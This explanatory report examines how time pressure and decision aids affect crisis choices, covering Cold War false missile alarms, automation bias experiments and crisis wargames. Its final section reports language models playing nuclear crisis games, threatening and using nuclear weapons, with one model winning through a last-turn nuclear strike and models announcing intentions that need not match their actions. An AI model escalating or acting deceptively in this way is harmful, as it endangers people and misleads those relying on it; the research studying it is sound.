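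Deadlines can make people more cautious. Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz found in 1981 that people choosing between gambles under severe time pressure preferred the safer ones and paid more attention to possible losses. In a crisis, that caution could still lead to acting too soon, because an air force commander who is worried about losing his bombers on the ground may feel that launching them is the safer option.

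These were laboratory tasks with small stakes, and nobody can run the same experiment on officers who believe missiles are on the way, though some of those officers have described the experience. William Odom, the military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, once took a call at four in the morning about a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon, which turned out to be a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a record in which he said he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Kennedy's advisers had days in 1962, but they too began with a narrow set of options.

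Institutions can create a sense of urgency that the facts do not require. In the University of Birmingham's *Crisis computing and the edge of uncertainty*, Martin Wählisch warns that once software promises to foresee crises, "deliberation risks becoming delay". He gives no measurements to support this argument, but officials could plausibly give up time to deliberate that they actually have.

### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

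Missile warning is the hardest test of this reasoning, because the deadline is real and a mistaken launch would be catastrophic. In the American system, satellites detected the heat of a missile's rocket motor, and ground radars independently tracked the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes checking one against the other as fundamental to the design.

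It had plenty of use. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or equipment changes, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases reached the next level, which brought in more senior officers. None reached the level that included the president, and none was an attack. The most serious false warnings on each side of the Cold War went as follows:

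| Date | What the system showed | Time to resolve | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet attack | Six to eight minutes | Satellites and radars detected nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Minutes to doubt it, about 33 to end the alert | No detections, an illogical pattern, and displays that disagreed |
| 6 June 1980 | Missiles again | Minutes to reject it, about 17 to end the alert | No detections |
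| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | About five minutes for the duty officer | An implausibly small attack, then clear radar screens |

The 1979 warning came from test data that had entered the live computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to Carter, reproduced in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officers at two other command posts had noticed inconsistencies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally and tracked none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officials judged the warning false in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident.

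The United States acted during those minutes. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, states that missile crews went on higher alert and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within weeks of the event, but he was also defending his department's system.

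During one of these alarms, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was called in the middle of the night by his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 missiles and then 2,200. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, who heard the story from Brzezinski. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation before waking the president. Odom rang again a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, and said that the other warning systems showed nothing. This independent check changed Brzezinski's mind about retaliating. The Archive dates the episode to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

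In June 1980, a faulty chip that cost 46 cents caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts, with zeros in the spaces for the number of attacking missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, saw a warning of two missiles and, 18 seconds later, of many more. NORAD told the command's officers that it had no sign of a launch, but they still sent the bomber crews to their planes to start the engines.

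Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong, but the alert continued for about half an hour. The duty officer at the Pentagon called the more senior conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That conference triggered its own procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. Three days later, engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, and the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again. Its duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards the command told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's message with the data straight from the sensors, an independent check that takes very little time.

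The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from satellites meant to give leaders more time to think. Soviet radars could give perhaps 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and the new satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the satellites reported a launch from Montana and then four more. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) says the system rated its report as highly reliable. Forden and colleagues think the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

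The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said that he and his staff spent the first 15 seconds in shock, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000). An automatic alert had already gone to the general staff. According to Russia Matters, Petrov had ten minutes to decide and used about half of them. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars, which could have detected real missiles only some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today. Petrov was right, but his reasoning would have been less safe against an enemy who used a few missiles to kill the leadership first. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false signals in both views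 at once.

Petrov's judgement was probably not the only thing that prevented a war, although popular accounts often suggest it was. Several levels of command stood above him, and the Soviet Union seems to have planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory before launching anything. Waiting would have been another check, though a very damaging one in a real attack. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by the US Navy officer Barbara Marsh, modelled the American choice between launching on warning and launching only under attack. She found accidental war significantly more likely with launch on warning.

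In all four alarms, people had enough time and either evidence from outside the faulty channel or at least a good reason to doubt it. The cases therefore support the rule about independent checks. They are weaker evidence of how likely the safeguards are to fail, partly because a false warning that nobody caught might have left no one to report it. They also happened in fairly favourable conditions. Wright thinks that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same alarms could have ended worse during a political confrontation or a Soviet missile test. As in the earlier example, officers who already put the chance of war at 10% would have read the same display very differently.

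### When speed helps

Defenders of faster analysis can cite the same history. When a machine error produced a false display at NORAD in 1979, officers could compare the display with the sensors in under a minute because other computers had processed the sensor data and sent it directly to their screens. Hart and Goldwater concluded that nobody could do the job without such systems. Better sensors had also allowed more time for decisions. American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites that followed gave 25 to 30.

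Better information can also remove the misunderstandings that lead to war. Rendall and colleagues, who mostly worry about an AI race, accept that advanced AI might be less subject to the emotions and mental shortcuts that make leaders misjudge each other, and that it could help states check whether others are keeping arms control agreements. If reliable pictures of Cuba had reached Kennedy a few weeks earlier in 1962, he could have begun the debate while more of the missile sites were unfinished. And leaders who understand an opponent better have less reason for the kind of fear that Schelling described.

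Delay can also be dangerous. On the morning of 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii saw a large formation of aircraft almost an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, and a duty officer assumed that they were American bombers. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that nuclear watch officers could make the same mistake. People who think a surprise attack is very unlikely look for harmless explanations, and an enemy could encourage this habit by causing a series of false alarms beforehand. The two senators similarly asked whether the officers who dealt well with bad data in June 1980 would have recognised a real attack if bad data had come first. A rule of always making one more check would fail in such a case.

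Which side of the argument is right depends partly on how much harm a mistaken action would do and whether anyone can undo it. If M is only a twentieth of L, the threshold is just under 5%, so a single alarm with a 9% chance of being real is enough. This is a fair defence of the order to start the bombers' engines, which Hart and Goldwater called prudent because the crews had only minutes to escape and could not attack without many further orders. The same alarm would not come close to justifying a launch. Yet even a reversible step can cause harm if the other side sees it and responds. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked about a chain reaction of alerts, a US defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

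A second condition is how officials use the time that faster tools save. If AI lets an analyst compare a satellite alarm with radar data in ten seconds instead of five minutes, fewer leaders will have to act on an unchecked warning. But if AI produces the alarm and three strike options in ten seconds while the radar still needs five minutes, leaders will have a detailed plan before they know whether they need one. No software could have given Petrov radar confirmation sooner, because the radars could not detect a missile until it had risen high enough. In cases like his, the useful thing to do with the time saved is to wait for the radar data.

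The reward for going first matters most in a confrontation between armed states. Schelling's 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* bases its case for restraint on forces that can survive an attack, and so need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing". Such forces reduce L, because a state that waits can still retaliate. They also reduce the opponent's reward for attacking, which reduces fear on both sides. Wright applied this to the American arsenal of 2015. If a Russian strike had destroyed all 450 land-based missiles, the United States would still have had about 1,050 warheads on submarines, so he saw little benefit in being able to launch the land-based missiles within minutes.

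An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar argument, that the risk of a surprise nuclear attack is probably not significant and that planners should compare it with the risk of launching by mistake. People who favour a quick launch answer that an enemy may attack because it expects the United States to hesitate. The submarines weaken this reply as long as an enemy can't find them. A state without a secure second force has a much harder choice, because it may lose the ability to respond at all if it waits for confirmation.

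## Do people trust machine advice too much under time pressure?

People in a hurry tend to rely more on machine advice, but the evidence is mixed on whether they also accept more of its mistakes. In some experiments they also rejected much of the correct advice. Both errors matter when a government uses a decision support system, because the person who decides is supposed to catch the software's mistakes and still use its correct advice.

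### Wrong acts, missed problems and rejected advice

Automation bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a fuel lorry that software has labelled a missile launcher. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software gave no alert, as when an analyst who looks only at flagged images overlooks a launcher in an unflagged one. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects correct machine advice, sometimes despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

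People can perform worse with a wrong decision aid than with no aid. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, asked people to spot aircraft on conflicting courses in an air traffic control task. People with an aid did better than those without one when the aid was correct, but made more errors when it was wrong.

Very reliable tools can make automation bias more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. One likely reason is that checking a good tool is dull and rarely turns up a mistake. Suppose each check takes two minutes. If a tool is wrong once in 10 outputs, an analyst who checks everything finds a mistake about every 20 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000, she finds one about every 33 hours, and few people can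 stay alert for that long.

An analyst can show more automation bias and still make fewer mistakes if her tool is more accurate. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors from a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. She is still misled by 2% of its outputs. With a tool that is wrong 0.1% of the time, she is misled by only 0.1% of outputs even if she never checks them. But she may carry the habit of not checking into a crisis, when the tool may have to handle unfamiliar data or an enemy who is trying to fool it. If its error rate then rises to 10%, she will be misled by 10% of its outputs, five times the rate with the less accurate tool.

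### The West Point experiment

Few experiments on automation bias have involved soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they went through ten harder ones, in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. They answered in each round, and in most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the advice's source as extensively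 tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

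The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones, mainly because they cover only trials with wrong advice. The raw rates cover every trial in the table's first row, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct and nobody could have followed wrong advice. If the advice was wrong in exactly half the trials, the raw counts would give rates of 7.8% for cadets and 18.0% for civilians in those trials, almost the same as the adjusted figures. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI therefore seems to have changed little.

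Kahn and colleagues treat the 45% figure as algorithm aversion and conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because they counted anyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right. If half the cadets' trials came with correct advice, the 229 refusals would be 89% of those trials. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so most of those "refusals" were probably agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

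The gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is much better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. Civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow advice, especially from a source they believe experts have tested. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against a difference in skill as the explanation, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

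The study cannot show that military training caused the difference, because training was not randomly assigned and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar.

The study also could not measure missed problems. When no advice arrived, participants gave a single answer and moved on, so the researchers could not see whether the lack of advice made them less watchful. The study cannot isolate the effect of time either, because every main round had a time limit and the researchers made rounds harder by hiding more of the aircraft as well as by shortening the limit.

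The civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds again had both less time and hidden features, so the difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

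In the study's best-known finding, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people with a little knowledge trust AI too readily, while those with more know its limits. These percentages include switches towards both correct and wrong advice, so they measure reliance rather than error.

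### What does time pressure add?

To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers have to give people the same kind of task with different amounts of time. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts assessed 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, assessed the same images with an AI estimate beside them. Each time, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level a laboratory needs for direct DNA sequencing.

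In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right when working alone gave a wrong answer in line with wrong AI advice. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Time pressure therefore seems to have made these errors larger but not more frequent.

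Both parts of that result are uncertain. With 19 cases on each side, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. With so few cases, a real change in frequency could also have gone undetected. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have occurred because people don't always judge the same image the same way twice.

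The finding that the experts relied more on the advice under pressure is better supported. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The pressure did not seem to make them less confident. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports average confidence of 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown and 3.63 with it.

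Under the countdown, the AI also reduced the experts' average error from 15.3 points to 12.2, a larger gain than without time pressure. But when experts crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and corrected a wrong answer only 29 times.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, in which 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people accepted 41% of the poor recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. The timer had this effect even though it only suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, turning red when they ran out, and people could continue after that.

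An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant rise. Participants worked both with and without a timer, and those who had worked with it kept working quickly after it was gone. Staff who get used to short deadlines may likewise keep hurrying when they no longer need to.

The results also differ for judging whether two photographs show the same person. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8% after 10 seconds. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the test was weak because the system made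 only two errors at each viewing time.

More reliance can be the right response to a deadline, because a person's own judgment usually gets worse in a hurry. Suppose that a person and a tool each choose between two answers and make independent errors. If the person is right with probability h and the tool with probability m, then when they disagree the chance that the tool is right is

m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)].

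With plenty of time, an analyst who is right 80% of the time should usually overrule a tool that is right 70% of the time, because the tool will be right in only 37% of their disagreements. If a deadline cuts her accuracy to 60%, the same tool will be right in 61% of them, and she should usually defer to it. Whether to act on the answer is a separate question that depends on how harmful a mistake would be, as in the act-or-wait rule.

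By this standard, the people in the face-matching experiment trusted the machine too little. The system was right 92% of the time, and the researchers had told them its accuracy. They were right 65% of the time alone and 79% with its help, so they would have scored higher by accepting its every answer.

The effect of a deadline may also depend on which step it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Less time to form the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it. A plausible explanation is that people who have no time to think again keep the answer they already have. If so, a deadline would make people who answered first less likely to take the AI's advice, whether good or bad. When the AI supplies the first answer, as when an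 image arrives already labelled, a deadline would make people more likely to accept its mistakes.

Experiments with military tasks are small or report only some of the relevant results. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that people planning missile strikes used automation more often under pressure but did not significantly change how they approached the problem. Using automation more often is not in itself a mistake. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice. They caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25, according to a summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making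 During Human-AI Interaction*.

Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with 4 or 15 seconds to choose and with or without AI advice. When a strike offered a military gain but carried a high risk to civilians or infrastructure, participants attacked about 60% of the time, and the researchers report no effect of time or AI on that choice. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the researchers do not report how often participants followed bad advice.

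The officers did feel slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average sense of responsibility fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with 4 seconds. Nobody showed that these shifts affected a strike. They would matter if officers who feel less responsible also check less carefully, which the experiment did not test.

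### The USS Vincennes and the opposite error

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment, so greater trust in the system would have saved the aircraft.

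It is less clear that the crew distrusted the machine. People who are convinced that an attack is coming may dismiss any evidence against it, whether it comes from a screen or a colleague. As at West Point, an observer can see that someone did not follow the advice but cannot easily see why. The reason matters for prevention, because proof that a system is reliable might persuade a crew that doubts the system but would probably do less for one already convinced of an attack.

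The reverse error occurred in 2003 with the Patriot, an American air defence missile system. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents that killed three people, in which the system's automated tracking and its method of telling friend from foe both failed. Established practice had encouraged crews to leave the automated settings in place. An organisation's procedures can therefore cause errors of commission even if its operators are no more trusting than anyone else. A standing order to trust the machine might have saved the airliner in 1988, but it would not have prevented the 2003 accidents.

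### Training, reliability labels and answering first

Training is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is indirect. The cadets' low rate of automation bias is consistent with military education working, and West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. But in the combined sample, people's background in AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. The nine-country results even suggest that a short introductory course could backfire. If the rise and fall in reliance reflects how individuals change as they learn, a little teaching would make them trust AI more before further teaching made them cautious. The study compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show whether this happens.

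Skill in the task may be at least as useful. Among the pathologists, those with more professional experience tended to rely less on the AI. The formula for disagreements shows that the more accurate an expert is, the more often she is right to overrule the tool. But less reliance is not always better, since experienced people can also be stubborn.

Telling people how well a tool has performed can affect how they respond to its advice. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when the source was described as still being tested. It made little difference to them whether the source was an AI or a person. Comparable civilians changed their answers at almost the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7% and 11.4% respectively.

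Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It was a sensible response to the label, but the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the source labelled as tested was no more likely to be right than the untested one. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed the same tool more when researchers told them it was highly accurate than when researchers gave a lower figure. A false or outdated label can therefore harm decisions as much as an accurate one improves them.

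Even a correct accuracy figure is an average, so an analyst can use it to judge how far to trust a tool in general, but not to identify which of today's outputs is wrong. Tests on last year's images may also be a poor guide to how the tool will handle a new kind of camouflage. The face-matching participants knew the system's exact accuracy and still overruled it too often. Kokje and colleagues cite mixed results for explanations of how a tool reached its answer. The explanations improved decisions in some studies, made no difference in others, and in others led people to accept more bad advice.

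Asking people to commit to a judgment before they see the advice has the most direct evidence behind it. In the experiment with the alien patients, people under time pressure accepted 59% of poor recommendations when the advice came first, but 44% when they had to answer first. Answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. At those speeds, a team would handle 65 alerts an hour instead of 88. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 76% and 74%, so the extra time mostly changed the kind of mistakes people made.

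The benefit of answering before seeing the machine's advice may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted many poor recommendations in the first half of the session usually did so in the second half too. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised this group's accuracy from 55% to 70%, while the more sceptical group gained little. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a headquarters could use exercises to find out which staff need slowing down.

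Kokje and colleagues tested related ideas in three face-matching experiments, without a deadline. In one, people answered alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. They became less likely to follow the advice, including when it was correct, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The tool was wrong in only 3 of every 40 cases, so general scepticism could prevent few errors and could cause many more. Scepticism is more useful with a tool like the one in the alien puzzles, which gave a poor recommendation 40% of the time.

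Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice does not always take longer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared clinicians who saw an X-ray and the AI's findings together with clinicians who made their own diagnosis first. Swaroop and colleagues report that the two groups took about the same amount of time. They also note that experts who have already put effort into a diagnosis may pay less attention to the AI's advice.

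Participants at West Point and in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues gave an answer before they received any advice. These studies may therefore understate the automation bias that occurs with systems like Maven, which put labels directly onto images. In some kinds of work, asking staff to answer first would use up most of the time the machine could have saved, as when an officer must draft her own plan before she sees the machine's. Writing one sentence about what she expects the plan to look like would be much quicker, but these experiments did not test whether so small a commitment is enough.

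None of these remedies does much when the software misses a problem. An analyst cannot question advice she never receives, or commit to a judgment about an image nobody has asked her to look at. A headquarters could have someone inspect a random sample of unflagged images, but this is a poor way to find a rare threat. If one unflagged image in 10,000 shows a missile launcher, someone who inspects 300 unflagged images has about a 3% chance of seeing one.

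## What do crisis games show about AI and escalation?

Crisis games have produced mixed results on AI and escalation. AI made players more cautious in some games and more forceful in others, and AI models that play by themselves often threaten nuclear attack. None of the games directly tests whether faster analysis makes escalation more likely.

In a wargame, researchers put people or AI models into an invented conflict and record their choices. They can repeat the game with one thing changed, which they can't do with a real crisis. So far they have mostly changed what players know about a rival's AI, or how much authority an AI has, rather than how much time the players have.

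### What players know about a rival's AI

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the games described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security, advised Green State, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS split the players at random into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI. One group knew what AI Purple State had, while the other knew that it used AI but not how the AI fitted into its decisions.

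In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which ranged from diplomacy to military moves. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were. They also rated nuclear risk similarly in the later rounds, after Purple State had bombed Green State's ally and then struck Green State's own air bases and early-warning radars.

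The groups did differ in how they responded to that last attack. Players who knew about Purple State's AI chose limited strikes, while players who did not know chose a harsher conventional response and argued that hitting hard would keep the war from growing. The difference was statistically significant, but CSIS made several comparisons, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

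Twenty-nine players are too few to support CSIS's conclusion, based on the groups' similar crisis strategies, that AI "does not pose risks on its own". If half of one group chose a particular response, about 93% of the other group would have to choose it for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive player could have changed several people's choices. CSIS itself calls for more players, including more from outside the United States.

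The games also provide little evidence about speed, because both groups faced the same sequence of events and neither received faster tools or a shorter deadline. The script had Purple State escalate in every round whatever the players did, so the games could not show whether a cautious reply would have calmed it.

In discussion, players who knew about Purple State's AI talked about disrupting the systems that informed its leaders, to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Players in the other group were willing to slow their own operations to allow time for diplomacy. Experienced officials may therefore react to a fast opponent by trying to slow the crisis. Attacking the opponent's decision systems is a dangerous way to do so, though, because the opponent may think a larger attack is coming.

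### AI that advises and AI that decides

In other experiments, the decision-makers' own side uses the AI. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

If experts hesitate to act on a machine's analysis, they may be showing restraint or distrust. Experts who doubt the analysis will avoid some needless strikes, but they will also hold back when its warning is correct. If leaders wait for human analysts to confirm what the machine found, faster analysis will not produce a faster decision.

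The experts thought retaliation was more justified when an accident that killed American troops involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. A government that blames an accident on its software may therefore make matters worse. The study came out shortly before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, so attitudes may have changed since.

Christopher Whyte, who studies homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. He compared a crisis without AI, one in which AI supported the decision-makers, and one in which it could make decisions itself. According to the school, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI could make decisions. When it only supported them, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI.

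Maven and the tools in the Air Force trials are aides, so Whyte's result gives little reason to expect them to make officers hesitate. But the distinction between an aide and a decision-maker can become unclear when an officer has formal authority but little chance to use it, as when the officer has two minutes to approve one of ten machine-made plans.

Whyte found a similar pattern when the AI belonged to the attacker. In this simulation, nearly 700 homeland security and emergency management professionals in Britain, Germany, Slovenia and the United States responded to a foreign government's interference in an election. Some faced human hackers, some faced hackers with AI tools, and some learned that an AI program was directing the whole operation. The VCU Wilder School reports that people who faced the AI-directed operation tended to doubt their training, hesitate and ask for more intelligence,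 while the others mostly followed their training.

The small group of people who believed that AI could fully replace their profession reacted very differently, taking risks and acting against their training. Whyte (2025) also reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* that education did less to steer them towards prudent choices. He could not assign beliefs at random, so people who hold this view may simply be bolder to begin with. Still, an emergency service should not assume that all its staff will respond to powerful AI with caution.

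Even an AI assistant can slow leaders down if they have never used it before. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which experts worked through an unfolding crisis over Taiwan. When the organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant, the experts immediately asked to know more about it. Leaders in a real crisis would also need time to weigh the assistant's output and make sure it was authentic. An unfamiliar tool could therefore save staff hours of work, but leaders could then spend some of that time learning about the tool and checking its output. Governments could avoid much of this delay by having leaders practise with the tool beforehand.

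### Models under a deadline

Researchers have also had large language models (AI systems trained on text) play both sides of a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear power. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

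The models chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. All-out conventional war scored 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850.

Nine games had no deadline apart from a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns if neither side had already won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game. The median of its highest score in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's stayed near 850. The table gives each model's average action, along with its wins against the other two models:

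| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Two of the three models hardly changed their average action, so the large deadline effect comes from GPT-5.2 alone. Even for that model, it is hard to say how much the deadline mattered, because Payne did not compare identical crises with and without one. The games without a deadline were about keeping allies and about a rising power challenging an established one. The games with a deadline were about a winner-takes-all race for minerals, a military standoff, a plot to overthrow the government, and an enemy that seemed to be preparing a nuclear first strike. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that failing to act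 first meant "certain destruction", which might well lead a model to escalate with or without a time limit. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

The deadlines were also set in turns rather than minutes, and GPT-5.2 went through the same steps on turn 15 as on turn 1. The games therefore did not reproduce the time pressure that makes people look at less of the evidence. They tested how a model behaves as a known deadline approaches.

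Payne's rules reward escalation on the last turn. The side that takes the more forceful action generally gains territory, and the side with more territory at the deadline wins. A model that is behind can therefore use a nuclear weapon on the last turn, take the lead and win before its opponent can reply. GPT-5.2 did this on turn 15 of the race for minerals, winning with a limited nuclear strike after writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". A real government would still face retaliation the next day. The scoring may also help explain why no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

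Only Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of accidents that Payne built into the game. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which scores 950 and is one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which scores 725, and the accident raised it three steps.

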